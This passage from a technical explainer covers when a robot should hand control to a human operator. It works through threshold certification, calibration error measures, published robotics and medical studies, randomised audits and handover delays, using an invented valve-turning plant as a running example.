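where C(N, i) is the number of ways in which i of the N runs can fail. A small P means that luck is an unlikely explanation for the result.

Each additional candidate gives luck another chance. Suppose 20 thresholds all have failure rates exactly at the limit, and each has a 10% chance of passing. If the tests were independent, at least one would pass 88% of the time. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the permitted error among the candidates:

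certify if P ≤ δ/K

Here K is the number of candidates, and δ is the permitted chance of certifying any threshold that breaks the limit. For 90% confidence, δ is 10%.

In the invented plant, the engineers want to be 90% confident that no more than 5% of turns will fail. They try three thresholds, including the 5% from the cost formula, and make 200 turns with each. With three candidates, P must be no higher than 0.1 ÷ 3, or about 0.033.

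| Threshold | Failures in 200 turns | Ask rate | P | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2 | 30% | 0.002 | Yes |
| 5% | 4 | 18% | 0.026 | Yes |
| 8% | 6 | 9% | 0.124 | No |

They choose the 5% threshold because it has the lower ask rate of the two certified candidates. At the 8% threshold, 3% of the turns failed, which is below the limit. But a robot with a true failure rate of 5% would do at least that well in about one in eight sets of trials, so the evidence is too weak to certify the 8% threshold.

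Liu and colleagues used ten candidates and 95% confidence, which requires a P of 0.005 or less. In their example, with 50 runs without a failure and a limit of 10%, P is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.0052. This is well below the level needed to certify a single candidate, but slightly too high for ten.

### Results in simulation

Liu and colleagues tested R2-VLA on simulated robot-arm tasks, using three control models and four groups of tasks. They set a target success rate for each of the 12 combinations, from 35% for long tasks with the weakest model to 80% for shorter tasks with the strongest. R2-VLA met the target in 11 of them. In the other, the control model π0-FAST succeeded 78.9% of the time against a target of 80%. With about 1,000 test runs, chance could explain that gap.

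They also compared the learned prediction with three other ways of deciding when to ask. The first used the visual distance between the current camera image and the stored demonstrations, and the second used the entropy of the model's possible actions. They chose a separate threshold for each of these two scores by the same procedure. The third method asked at random, at the same rate as R2-VLA. The table gives averages over the four groups of tasks.

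| When the robot asked | MiniVLA: success | Ask rate | π0-FAST: success | Ask rate | OpenVLA: success | Ask rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 51.8% | 0% | 62.8% | 0% | 57.4% | 0% |
| At random | 54.9% | 20.8% | 65.5% | 49.0% | 60.3% | 33.3% |
| Image far from the demonstrations | 58.5% | 34.0% | 68.1% | 59.6% | 66.8% | 51.4% |
| High entropy | 58.8% | 34.0% | 70.2% | 59.1% | 67.3% | 51.6% |
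| Large predicted difference (R2-VLA) | 62.8% | 20.8% | 72.0% | 49.0% | 68.6% | 33.3% |

With all three models, the learned prediction gave the highest success rate and needed fewer requests than distance or entropy. The timing of requests matters a lot. With π0-FAST, expert help at half of all decisions raised success by only 2.7 percentage points when the robot asked at random times, compared with 9.2 points for R2-VLA.

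Part of the advantage came from how the researchers trained the predictor. They gave the control model some misleading demonstrations, such as one from a later stage of the right task, so that the predictor could learn when demonstrations lead to bad movements. Without this training, the ask rate with π0-FAST was 61.7%, and success was 70.5%.

Even the best result involves a lot of help. If each task has 20 decisions, an ask rate of 49% means 980 requests per 100 tasks, which prevent about nine failures. Asking is then worthwhile only if a failure is more than about 100 times as bad as a request. The "expert" was a separately trained policy that could answer hundreds of requests without delay or fatigue, so the tests don't show how R2-VLA would perform with a human operator.

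The paper also leaves a discrepancy unexplained. With 200 trial runs, ten candidate thresholds and a target of 80% success, the test certifies a threshold only if at most 25 runs fail, which means at least 87.5% succeed. In the later evaluation, only 79% to 83% of runs with the chosen thresholds succeeded in the three groups with that target. With only 50 trial runs, the test allowed at most two failures, or at least 96% success, yet the success rate in the evaluation was 79% to 84%. The trial tasks may have been easier than the evaluation tasks. If so, the guarantee wouldn't apply to the evaluation, even though R2-VLA met most of its targets.

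### How many runs a guarantee requires

The shortest route to a certificate is a series of runs without any failures. In that case P is (1 − ε)ᴺ, and the number of runs needed for each candidate is

N = ln(δ/K) ÷ ln(1 − ε), rounded up

For 90% confidence, this gives:

| Failure limit | Runs for one candidate | Runs for each of 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 104 |
| 1% | 230 | 528 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 5,296 |

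Each candidate threshold needs its own runs, so testing more of them takes longer. At 30 turns an hour, certifying one threshold for the valve robot's 5% limit would take an hour and a half, and testing 20 would take 2,080 turns, or about 69 hours. For a limit of 0.1%, one threshold would take 77 hours, and 20 would take about 3,500. The plant can save most of this time by testing only a few plausible thresholds, such as the one from the cost formula and one on either side.

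The 5% limit requires 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, and 105 with two. The engineers must choose the number of runs in advance, because continuing until the result looks good would increase the probability of passing by chance.

The shortest plan also rejects many robots that meet the 5% limit. A robot with a true failure rate of 2% has only a 40% chance of completing 45 runs without a failure. With 200 runs, the test allows up to five failures, and the same robot passes 79% of the time.

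More trial runs can also reduce how often the robot asks for help, because they let engineers certify less cautious thresholds. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of trial runs from 50 to 400, the average ask rate with π0-FAST fell from 55.1% to 45.9%, while the success rate stayed at about 72%.

The binomial test counts every failure equally, whether the robot leaves a valve half open or snaps the stem. The plant could set a separate limit of 0.1% for snapped stems, but certifying a threshold against that limit would take at least 2,302 runs. If 1% of the operator's assisted turns fail and the robot does no better alone, no amount of testing will certify a limit below 1%.

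### What the guarantee covers

A certified 5% limit on the failure rate applies to the average over tasks like those in the trials. Suppose one valve in ten is wet, and the robot, with whatever help it requests, fails at 1% of dry valves and 40% of wet ones. The average failure rate is 4.9%, so the threshold meets the limit even though the robot is unreliable at wet valves.

The limit doesn't apply separately to each range of scores either. The failure rate among turns that score just below the threshold, where the robot still works alone, could be much higher than 5%. Averaging over time can hide a similar problem. Lin and colleagues studied software agents that worked for up to 50 steps and found overconfidence late in the runs, which wasn't visible when they pooled the results from all stages.

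The 90% confidence level describes the testing procedure. If many plants ran these trials, at most 10% of them would certify a threshold that breaks the limit. A plant can't tell from its own trials whether its threshold is one of these.

The basic conformal guarantee is weaker in this respect because it also averages over the calibration samples that could have been drawn. With a sample of 80 tasks and a target of 85%, as in the work of Yuan and colleagues, the true rate varies between samples with a standard deviation of about four percentage points, so two teams using the same method might get 81% and 89%. With the nine valves in the earlier example, the standard deviation is 12 points.

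Both kinds of guarantee depend on how the engineers choose the sample. If the robot turns the same dry valve 45 times in one afternoon, the engineers learn only how it handles that valve in those conditions. To represent a year's work, the trials have to include night shifts, wet weather and worn handwheels about as often as the robot will encounter them. The operator must also be typical, because the guarantee may not hold for a trainee if the plant's best operator answered every request during the trials.

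### When the robot, its memory or the site changes

Trial runs test a particular combination of control model, risk score, threshold, helper and tasks. If any of them changes, the old results may no longer apply, and the engineers need new runs to confirm the threshold or choose another.

A change of site can push the robot's failure rate over the limit even if the robot stays the same. If the valve robot moves to a plant where 30% of the handwheels are wet, its average failure rate rises from 4.9% to 12.7%. Its failure rates at dry and wet valves are unchanged, but it now meets more wet valves, which it fails at more often.

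Changes to the robot can affect both its movements and its scores. A new gripper may hold wet wheels better, and a new camera may raise the uncertainty at every valve. Yuan and colleagues recalibrate after the robot trains on human corrections, because the training changes its movements.

Adding to the robot's memory has a similar effect. R2-VLA can store the expert's corrections and look them up later. The control model stays the same, but it may receive different examples in the same situation, so both its movement and its predicted difference from the expert can change. In the tests with π0-FAST, success rose and the ask rate fell as the memory grew. The certified threshold also changed, in a different pattern for each group of tasks, so the original threshold would have carried no guarantee for the improved robot.

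Liu and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with fresh trial runs after each update. To keep overall confidence at 95%, they divide the permitted 5% error equally among the rounds. With five rounds and ten candidates per round, each test may have at most a 0.1% chance of error. For a failure limit of 5%, each candidate would then need 135 runs without a failure, compared with 104 if there were only one round. Making fewer, larger memory updates would therefore reduce the testing needed.

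Between rounds, the plant can watch for a change by recording failed turns. If the true failure rate is still at most 5%, the chance of six or more failures in 50 turns is less than 4%. A count that high would justify sending every turn to the operator until the engineers have run new trials. A low count would be weaker evidence that the rate is still at most 5%, since a robot with a failure rate of 10% has five or fewer failures in 50 turns about 62% of the time.

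## What happens when risk is misestimated near the threshold

Suppose the invented valve robot makes 10,000 turns in a year and its gate works as designed, with the threshold at 5%. The robot estimates a 4% risk of failure for 2,000 of these turns, but 8% of them fail. Since 4% is below the threshold, the robot makes all 2,000 turns alone, and the 160 failures cost the plant 16,000 units. With the operator's help, only 20 turns would have failed, and the plant would have paid 10,000 units, 8,000 for her time and 2,000 for the failures. The wrong estimates cost the plant an extra 6,000 units.

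Scores can also be too high. Suppose the robot gives 2,000 turns a score of 6%, when only 3% would fail if it worked alone. It calls the operator for every one, which costs 10,000 units in total. Working alone would have led to 60 failures and cost 6,000 units, so the needless handovers added 4,000 units.

An error in the risk score doesn't change whether the robot calls the operator if the score and the true failure rate are on the same side of the threshold. For example, if 2,000 turns have a score of 30% and a true failure rate of 34%, and both are above the threshold, the robot calls the operator, as it would have with the correct score.

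| Score of the 2,000 turns | True failure rate | Decision | Expected calibration error | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 8% | Works alone but should ask | 0.008 | 6,000 units |
| 6% | 3% | Asks but should work alone | 0.006 | 4,000 units |
| 30% | 34% | Asks, as it should | 0.008 | None |

Each row assumes that the scores of the other 8,000 turns are right. A gap of four percentage points on a fifth of the turns gives an expected calibration error of 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008. The first and last rows have the same calibration error, although the misestimate in one adds 6,000 units of loss and the misestimate in the other adds none.

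### The loss from one wrong decision

The threshold t is the risk at which both modes cost the same. If L is the loss from a failed turn and p the true risk of working alone, autonomous execution costs pL and semi-autonomous execution costs tL. A wrong choice between them therefore costs an extra

L × |p − t|

For a turn with a true risk of 8%, the extra loss is 100 × 0.03 = 3 units, and 2,000 such turns give the 6,000 units in the table. The score affects the result only by putting the turn on the wrong side of the threshold, so the extra loss is the same whether the robot scored the turn at 4.9% or 1%.

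Small errors in estimated risk do little harm near a cost-based threshold because the two modes are almost equally good there. If the true risk is 5.1% and the estimate is 4.9%, the robot chooses the wrong mode, but the plant loses only 0.1 units on average.

The loss grows faster than the error. Suppose true risks are spread evenly around the threshold, with 500 turns for each percentage point, and every score is one point too low. Then 500 turns end up on the wrong side, at an average loss of half a unit, or 250 units in all. If every score is three points too low, 1,500 turns are on the wrong side, at an average loss of 1.5 units, or 2,250 in all, so three times the error produces nine times the loss.

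Errors also cause more loss when many turns have risks near the threshold. If 2,000 turns all have a true risk of 5.5% and a score of 4.5%, the one-point error adds 1,000 units of loss, four times as much as in the evenly spread case. A robot that turns the same model of handwheel all day could easily produce such a cluster.

Medical researchers have studied the same problem, because doctors often treat patients whose predicted risk is above a threshold. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* warns that miscalibration close to the treatment threshold especially affects the benefit of a risk model. This fits the valve arithmetic, because errors near the threshold are the most likely to change a decision. Each changed decision adds little loss, but enough of them can make a model worse than having none. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*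 explains that a model that underestimates risk can do worse than treating everyone, and one that overestimates it can do worse than treating no one. If every turn in the plant had a score of 4% and a true risk of 8%, the gate would never call the operator, and the average loss would be 8 units per turn, compared with 5 for calling every time.

### Measuring calibration where the decision is made

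Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, look for a measure of calibration that engineers can estimate from data and use to limit bad decisions. Expected calibration error meets only the second requirement. They prove that it sets an upper limit on the loss that engineers could avoid by interpreting the same scores better. In the valve plant, this limit is the calibration error times L, which is 0.8 units per turn, or 8,000 units over 10,000 turns. The actual losses in the table's first and last rows, 6,000 and zero, are both below this limit.

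The error in the robot's risk scores is hard to estimate. If the robot produces 10,000 different scores, each one belongs to a single turn, which either fails or doesn't, so no score has an observable failure rate. Engineers usually group the scores into bands, but the estimated error then depends on how they choose the bands. Rossellini and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a low expected calibration error for every kind of data unless its scores mostly take a limited number of values.

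Their alternative, cutoff calibration error, compares predicted and actual failures over whole ranges of scores:

cutoff calibration error = largest value, over all ranges, of |actual failures − predicted failures| ÷ all turns

In the table's first row, the range around 4% has 160 failures where the scores predicted 80, so the error is 80 ÷ 10,000, or 0.008. Rossellini and colleagues prove that any order-preserving correction of the scores can reduce the loss by at most twice this error. An order-preserving correction never gives a lower risk to a turn with a higher original score, which rules out policies such as asking for help at 4% and 8% but not at 6%.

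Engineers can estimate this measure from a finite sample, but the published guarantee is very loose. With 10,000 turns, the estimate is guaranteed with 90% confidence to be within 22 percentage points of the true value. Getting within 0.8 points would take about 7.7 million turns. Estimates will usually be much more accurate than the guarantee, because it covers every possible range and every kind of data. For a single band of 2,000 turns chosen in advance, with an 8% failure rate, the standard error is about 0.12 points.

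Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, examine which corrections engineers can test in this way. No finite sample is enough to estimate the avoidable loss if engineers allow every smooth correction curve, but the problem becomes manageable if they allow only curves that preserve the order of the risk estimates, or curves that cross any given level a limited number of times. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another measure, rankECE, and claims that it also has both properties.

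Cutoff calibration error still doesn't distinguish the table's first row from its last. The range around 30% has 680 failures where the scores predicted 600, so the error is again 0.008. The measure takes the worst range because it is meant for users whose thresholds may differ. A plant that knows its threshold can check calibration there alone. According to *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, if the failure rate rises with the score, calibration at the threshold is necessary and sufficient to ensure that no recalibrated version of the score gives better decisions. For the valve robot, turns scored 5% should fail 5% of the time. Errors elsewhere don't matter as long as they leave each turn on the right side of the threshold.

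Tiny changes in the scores can break this condition. Rossellini and colleagues give an example that carries over to the valve plant. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 turns are certain to fail if the robot works alone and the rest are certain to succeed, but the robot can't tell them apart and scores every turn at 5%. That score is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose a software update changes the score to 4.9% for the turns that would fail and 5.1% for the turns that would succeed. The robot makes all 500 failing turns alone and calls the operator for the other 9,500. The scores are only about 0.1 percentage points away from calibrated ones, yet almost every decision is wrong. Errors do little harm when the true risk is close to the threshold, and a small change in the score doesn't guarantee that it is.

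### Accurate forecasts of loss

Calibration also affects whether a plant can predict its losses. In the table's first row, the scores predict 80 failures and a loss of 8,000 units, but the plant loses 16,000. *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration* (Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) calls this difference the reliability gap. The paper studies forecasts of quantities such as a patient's length of stay, which a hospital uses to book a new patient if a current one is likely to leave soon. A forecast can be right on average over all patients and still mispredict the loss from such a rule. The paper's remedy, threshold calibration, requires forecasts to be calibrated separately for the cases on each side of a decision, at every possible threshold. The algorithm finds the split with the largest error, corrects each side and repeats.

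Threshold calibration reduced the reliability gap more than the alternatives did on hospital data, wealth estimates from satellite images and several standard datasets. The actual losses stayed about the same or fell slightly. Sahoo and colleagues say that predicting a loss accurately is different from making the best decisions.

Errors on the same side of the threshold can cancel out too. Suppose the turns below the threshold consist of 2,000 with a score of 4% that fail 8% of the time and 4,000 with a score of 3% that fail 1% of the time. The predicted total is 80 + 120 = 200 failures, and the actual total is 160 + 40 = 200. The totals match, but the plant still loses 6,000 units by not calling the operator for the first group. To find this error, engineers need to compare predicted and actual failures within narrower bands of scores.

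In the table's second row, the plant expected to pay 5 units per turn for the operator's help and the remaining failures, and it did. Its accounts don't show the 4,000 units it could have saved.

### Hard limits and the collaboration study

The argument that small errors do little harm assumes a threshold that balances two kinds of loss, so it doesn't apply to a limit fixed by a rule. If a safety rule allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, a system with two breaks the rule, however little harm the extra failure would do on average. Such limits also concern very rare events, where a risk score that looks accurate in everyday use can be wrong by a large factor.

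Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, measured the effect for a robot arm that shares its workspace with a person. Cameras locate 13 of the person's joints, and a neural network predicts their positions over the next 0.4 seconds. The software draws a sphere around each predicted position. The robot brakes unless it could stop before any part of it reached the space the person might occupy.

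The size of the spheres depends on the network's estimate of its own error:

radius = multiplier × predicted standard deviation

For spheres that should contain the joint 99.99% of the time, the usual formula for normally distributed (Gaussian) errors gives a multiplier of about 4.6. This is right only if the errors are normal and the network predicts their spread correctly. Thumm and colleagues compared it with conformal multipliers, which they chose by measuring how large the errors in recorded movements were relative to the predicted spread.

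| | Gaussian spheres | Conformal spheres |
|---|---|---|
| Joint positions outside the sphere (target 0.01%) | 0.68% | 0.016% |
| Dangerous contacts in 265 billion simulated placements | 24,722 | 4 |
| Upper limit on dangerous failures per hour | 1.61 × 10⁻² | 9.50 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Median volume | 0.011 m³ | 0.090 m³ |

The rate of dangerous failures had to be below 10⁻⁶ per hour. The Gaussian spheres exceeded this limit by a factor of about 16,000, or roughly one dangerous failure every 62 hours, while the conformal spheres were 5% below it. The conformal spheres were also eight times as large, so the robot would have to stop or slow down for people further away. A conventional method that assumes people can move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second was safer still, at 1.62 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, but its median volume was 0.686 m³.

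Thumm and colleagues obtained these rates by placing recorded human movements at random positions around a simulated robot. The person was in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes per hour. If a real worker spent twice as long there, the conformal rate would probably exceed the limit. All the test movements came from one person, and the researchers removed any faster than 2 metres per second. They note that certification requires suitable hardware and protection against software faults as well as meeting the failure rate.

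### A different mix of tasks

A score can be calibrated at one site and wrong at another because the tasks are easier or harder on average. Suppose the valve robot's score is the true risk plus random noise. True risks at a plant follow a normal distribution, and the noise has the same spread. The best estimate of the true risk is then halfway between the score and the plant's average:

estimated true risk = (score + average risk) ÷ 2

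At a dry plant where the average risk is 2%, a score of 5% implies a true risk of 3.5%. At a wet plant where the average is 8%, the same score implies 6.5%. The score is more likely to come from an easy valve whose risk was overestimated at the dry plant, and from a hard valve whose risk was underestimated at the wet plant. For the gate to act at a true risk of 5%, its threshold on the raw score would have to be 8% at the dry plant and 2% at the wet plant. The normal distribution is a simplification, since it allows a few negative risks, but any noisy score behaves similarly.

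*Just Ask Jev* (2026) found this kind of error in a system that detects alignment failures in AI models. The expected calibration error was 0.047 across all benchmarks pooled together, but the median within single benchmarks was 0.168, where a perfectly calibrated score would have given 0.074 by chance. The detector ranked cases well, with a median AUC of 0.905, but its average score in a benchmark typically differed from the actual share of failures by 12.5 percentage points. A standard correction for changed base rates made the detector's decisions worse.

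Engineers can also change the mix by altering the training data. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a predictor of a rare heart complication in children with Kawasaki disease, which inflames blood vessels. The researchers repeated the rare cases in the training data to give the model enough examples, and the model then predicted about 18 times as many complications as occurred. Shifting every score by the same amount on the model's internal scale brought the predicted total into line with the actual one without changing how the patients ranked. But there were so few cases that the true number could still have been half or twice the prediction. The corrected scores agreed well with outcomes up to a risk of 10%, a range that included most patients, but were too high above that. A gate with a 5% threshold could tolerate those overestimates, as in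 the table's last row.

### Plans chosen for their low scores

Many robots consider several plans and carry out the one with the lowest estimated risk. If the estimates are noisy, the chosen plan is likely to be one whose risk the robot has underestimated.

Suppose the valve robot considers ten grips, each with a true risk of 6%, and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A single grip has a 16% chance of scoring below 5%. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is

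1 − 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 82%

The lowest of the ten grip scores averages about 4.5%. The robot would usually work alone on valves where it should ask for help, even though its scores are right on average over all the grips it considers. Checking calibration over all candidate grips wouldn't reveal the problem, because most of them are never used. Engineers need to compare scores with outcomes for only the grips the robot chooses.

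The underestimate grows when the robot considers more plans or when the scores are noisier. With a standard deviation of two percentage points, the lowest of ten scores averages 2.9%. An error that affects all the grips equally, such as glare over the whole handwheel, doesn't change which grip the robot chooses, but it still shifts the score.

The simplest correction is to score the chosen grip again with fresh data, for example from a second camera, and give only the new score to the gate. Since the robot didn't use the new score to choose the grip, that score averages the true 6%, and the chance that it falls below 5% returns to 16%. Running the same model on the same image would only repeat the original error.

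### Missing outcomes

The plant can measure how often the robot fails by itself only on turns the robot executes autonomously, because after a downgrade the log records outcomes with the operator's help. If 2,000 downgraded turns each have an estimated risk of 6%, the log will show about 20 failures, whether the robot would have failed on 3% or 9% of them by itself.

As a result, underestimates are easier to discover than overestimates. A plant manager would notice the 160 failures in the table's first row, but the needless handovers in the second row could go unnoticed for years. Sahoo and colleagues assume that predictions don't affect outcomes, but acknowledge that decisions based on predictions often do in practice.

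Retraining can make the predictor's risk estimates worse. If engineers treat operator-assisted turns the same as autonomous ones, the predictor may learn that attempts to turn wet handwheels fail only 1% of the time, which is the failure rate with the operator's help. Its scores for wet handwheels then fall below the threshold, and the robot starts turning them alone. If the engineers leave out the assisted turns, the predictor has no recent data on any task above the threshold.

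The operator's responses provide some evidence. If she approves the planned grip without changing it, the turn goes ahead much as it would have without her. But she approves the grips that look sound to her, so their failure rate is probably lower than that of all downgraded turns. When she moves the grip, nobody learns whether the original would have worked.

### Checks by score band

A plant can look for local errors by checking calibration one score band at a time. The natural place to start is just below the threshold, where the robot makes turns alone and the plant can see the outcomes.

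Such a check needs a fair number of turns. Suppose turns scored at 4% risk actually fail 8% of the time. After 50 turns, the engineers would expect four failures instead of two, but there would be a 14% chance of four or more even if the score were right. After 200 turns, they would expect 16 instead of eight, and the chance of 16 or more would be less than 1% if the score were right. At 30 turns an hour, with a fifth of them in this risk band, collecting 200 would take about 33 hours. If the score is wrong, that delay costs about 600 units.

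Narrow bands contain few failures, and errors within a wide band can cancel out and go unnoticed. One compromise is to put the same number of turns in each band and replace each score with its band's observed failure rate. Another is isotonic regression, which merges neighbouring groups until the failure rate never falls as the score rises. If three equal-sized groups with scores of 3%, 4% and 6% have failure rates of 3%, 8% and 6%, the method merges the last two and gives both a risk of 7%. Gopalan and colleagues prove that both methods come close to the best order-preserving correction, given enough data. Platt scaling has no such guarantee, and Rossellini and colleagues construct a case where it stays miscalibrated even with unlimited data because the true relationship between score and risk doesn't follow an S-shaped curve.

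Engineers can also leave the scores unchanged and adjust the threshold at each site. *Just Ask Jev* tested this with only ten labelled cases per benchmark. The F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 0.706 to 0.793. On cases with more carefully checked labels, where the original threshold already worked well, the same adjustment lowered F1 by 0.025. Ten cases would be far too few for the valve robot, since even at a failure rate of 8% they would usually include one failure or none.

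### Margins and upper confidence limits

A more cautious gate could use an upper confidence limit on the failure rate instead of the best estimate. If four of 100 turns in a band have failed, the estimate is 4%, but the 90% upper limit is 7.8%, which is above the threshold, so the robot would ask for help. If 40 of 1,000 have failed, the upper limit is 4.9% and the robot could work alone. If the true rate is 4%, each needless request loses 1 unit, for a total of about 900 units between the 100th turn and the 1,000th.

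The observations in the sample must be independent. In the collaboration study, the network predicted movement from the last 50 camera frames, so consecutive predictions shared 49 of them. Thumm and colleagues therefore used a smaller sample size in their calculation. The observed counts alone imply about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Their final figure, the upper limit at 99.999% confidence, is about five times as high to allow for chance. The valve robot's ten checks per second would need a similar adjustment because they all belong to one turn.

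For a threshold based on costs, uncertainty alone doesn't justify a margin. Suppose the true failure rate in a band is equally likely to be 2% or 6%. At the average rate of 4%, working alone costs 4 units and asking costs 5, so the robot should work alone even though the rate may be 6%. Only the average matters, because the loss rises in proportion to the risk. A margin makes more sense when the plant must meet a hard limit, or when the estimates tend to err in one direction, as they do when a planner picks the lowest score.

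Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, look instead for the threshold with the smallest possible regret in the worst case. Their opening example has a threshold of 5% and a patient with a predicted risk of 4%. If any score could be wrong by up to α, they show that a threshold t below 50% should become

- t, if α is at most t;
- 2t − α, if α is between t and 2t;
- zero, if α is larger.

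With a 5% threshold, errors of up to four points require no change to the threshold. An error of six points lowers it to 4%, and an error of ten points lowers it to zero, because risk can't be negative. If a valve's estimated risk is 4% and the error may be six points, the true risk is between 0% and 10%. Working alone and asking could then each waste at most 5 units. At an estimate of 5%, the true risk could be as high as 11%, so the worst case is worse for working alone than for asking.

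If the engineers know only the average error, the threshold must fall much faster, because all the error could be concentrated in a few turns. The threshold stays at 5% until the average error reaches 5 points, then falls almost to zero by 5.3 points.

Rothblum and Yona tested thresholds that allow for model error, using records of 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injuries and a model that predicted death within six months. The model was less well calibrated for patients who had suffered a lack of oxygen, and at some thresholds using it was worse for them than not using it. A cautious threshold that allowed for an average error of 20 points almost eliminated this harm. Cautious thresholds also helped when the model had little training data, but with more data, those that allowed for large errors lost much of the model's benefit.

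Margins on physical distance also lengthen a robot's path. In simulated navigation, Kumar and colleagues found that a fixed safety margin made paths 12.2% longer on average than paths planned without one, while a learned margin that varied with the surroundings added only 4.5%. For the valve robot, a separate allowance for wet handwheels would similarly add fewer switches to semi-autonomous execution than a lower threshold at every valve.

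### A middle zone

Between working alone and calling the operator, a robot may have cheaper options, such as slowing down or looking again.

Suppose that turning a valve slowly halves the loss from a failure, to 50 units, but takes robot time worth 1 unit. The three options then cost

- 100p for a turn at normal speed;
- 50p + 1 for a slow turn;
- 5 for a turn with the operator's help.

A slow turn has the lowest expected loss when the true risk is between 2% and 8%, so the engineers could make the robot slow down when the score is in that range. In the table's first row, where the true risk is 8%, a slow turn would have an expected loss of 5 units, the same as calling the operator, so the extra loss of 6,000 units would disappear. The robot would still fail 160 times, but each failure would do half as much damage. In the second row, where the true risk is 3%, a slow turn would have an expected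 loss of 2.5 units, less than either of the other options.

These results depend on how much the slower speed reduces the loss. If the loss fell only to 80 units, a slow turn would never be better than both alternatives. Slowing down may limit the damage when a gripper slips, but it would not help if the robot were turning the wrong valve.

A second look is useful when its result could change the decision. Suppose half the valves scored 5% have a true risk of 3% and the other half 7%. Working alone on these valves costs 5 units on average, the same as asking for help. If a second look could tell the two groups apart, the robot would work alone on the 3% valves and ask for help with the 7% valves. This would lower the average cost to 4 units, so the look is worth up to 1 unit. It is worth nothing at a valve scored 1%, where the true risk can't be more than 2%, because the robot would work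 alone either way. The robot should move its camera before looking again, since glare from the same position would produce the same error.

*Just Ask Jev* offers some evidence that scores near a threshold should be handled separately. Its detector's median accuracy rose from 79.3% to 93.3% when only the half of its decisions with scores furthest from 50% were counted. The paper suggests sending the other half to a person or another model. But a middle zone around the threshold can miss a task whose true risk is near the threshold if its score is far off. For example, a valve task with a true risk of 15% and a score of 1% would go straight to autonomous execution.

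### Randomised audits

To learn how the robot would do without help, the plant has to let it work alone on some of the turns it would normally downgrade. Suppose the engineers randomly choose 200 of the 2,000 turns scored 6% and have the robot make them without calling the operator. If the true failure rate is 3%, about six will fail. If the true rate were 6%, six or fewer would fail only about 4% of the time, so this result would be good evidence that the score is too high.

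Auditing turns just above the threshold adds little expected loss, for the same reason that small errors in the score do. If the score is right, each audited turn adds 1 unit of loss compared with asking, or 200 units in total. If the true rate is 3%, the audit saves 400 units, and correcting the score would save 2 units on every later turn of this kind. At a score of 30%, each audited turn would add 25 units, and the result would be unlikely to change any decision, so the engineers should concentrate on turns just above the threshold.

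The turns the robot tries alone have to be chosen at random. If the operator chooses them, she will pick the ones that look easy, and their failure rate will be too low. When the engineers combine the results with other data, they should count each audited turn ten times, because it represents ten turns in that band.

Audits aren't acceptable everywhere. At the steam valve, where a failure costs 500 units and the threshold is 1.8%, one audited turn with a true risk of 6% would cost 21 units more on average than asking. Where a failure could injure someone, the plant shouldn't remove help just to collect data. It could test the robot on a depressurised line or a spare valve instead, though the results might not apply to a hot, vibrating pipe. Before correcting a grip, the operator could also record whether she thinks it would have failed. This adds no physical risk, but it measures her judgement,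 and she may be wrong about the same wet handwheels as the robot.

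## The handover to a person and what follows it

After a downgrade, some time passes before the operator's help has any effect. The software has to register the high score and send the request. The operator then has to notice the request, work out what the robot was about to do, choose a response and carry it out. If the robot keeps moving in the meantime, even a correct downgrade can come too late.

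### Warning time

A robot needs a warning time equal to the sum of these delays. Suppose the hypothetical valve robot is driving along a gangway at 0.5 metres per second when its risk score jumps because a hose is lying across the floor.

| Stage | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| The filtered score passes the threshold | 0.4 s | 0.2 m |
| The request reaches the control room | 0.6 s | 0.3 m |
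| The operator notices it and turns to the screen | 2 s | 1 m |
| She works out what is happening | 3 s | 1.5 m |
| She decides what to do | 1 s | 0.5 m |
| Her command reaches the motors | 1 s | 0.5 m |
| Total | 8 s | 4 m |

The robot travels 4 metres before the operator can change anything. Its risk score therefore has to respond to the hose from more than 4 metres away to leave room for braking. Otherwise, the robot must stop before asking the operator. If it brakes at 0.5 m/s² as soon as the filtered score passes the threshold, it stops after 1.4 seconds and 0.45 metres. It then won't hit the hose, however long the operator takes to respond.

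Planning for the average delay isn't enough. Suppose an operator takes eight seconds to reply on average and is equally likely to reply in any given second, however long the robot has already waited. Then 37% of replies take longer than eight seconds and 5% take longer than 24, in which time a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second would travel 12 metres. This is only an approximation, because real replies have a minimum time, but an operator who has left her desk can easily take that long.

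Many failures also develop faster than a person can respond. In Podolinsky and colleagues' real-arm trials, most of the failed grasps probably came too early for an operator who needs eight seconds to respond. For such tasks, a moving robot can use human help only if it can stop safely by itself.

### Hold states and dangerous stops

A hold state has to keep the danger from growing for as long as the operator may take to respond. The valve robot can draw back its arm and wait if it hasn't started a turn, but stopping halfway through one leaves the valve half open. If that wastes product worth 0.5 units a minute, an eight-second wait wastes less than 0.1 units, but an hour wastes 30. Letting go of the wheel may be worse, because the pressure in the pipe could turn the wheel back.

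Stopping can be dangerous in other ways too. A humanoid that freezes in mid-stride may fall, so it has to finish the step. A drone drops if it cuts its motors. A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind, and a robot parked on a gangway may block the way out in an emergency.

In surgery, the patient's tissue can move even when the robot's arm is still. *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that stitched the bowels of live pigs, which shift with every breath. If the arm froze with its needle in the tissue, the next breath could pull the tissue against the needle. A neural network used markers on the bowel to detect pauses in breathing, so that the robot could take images and plan during them. The network was right in 91.5% of tests on artificial tissue and 90% of tests on images from the pigs.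 The robot also requested new plans between stitches, when waiting was safer.

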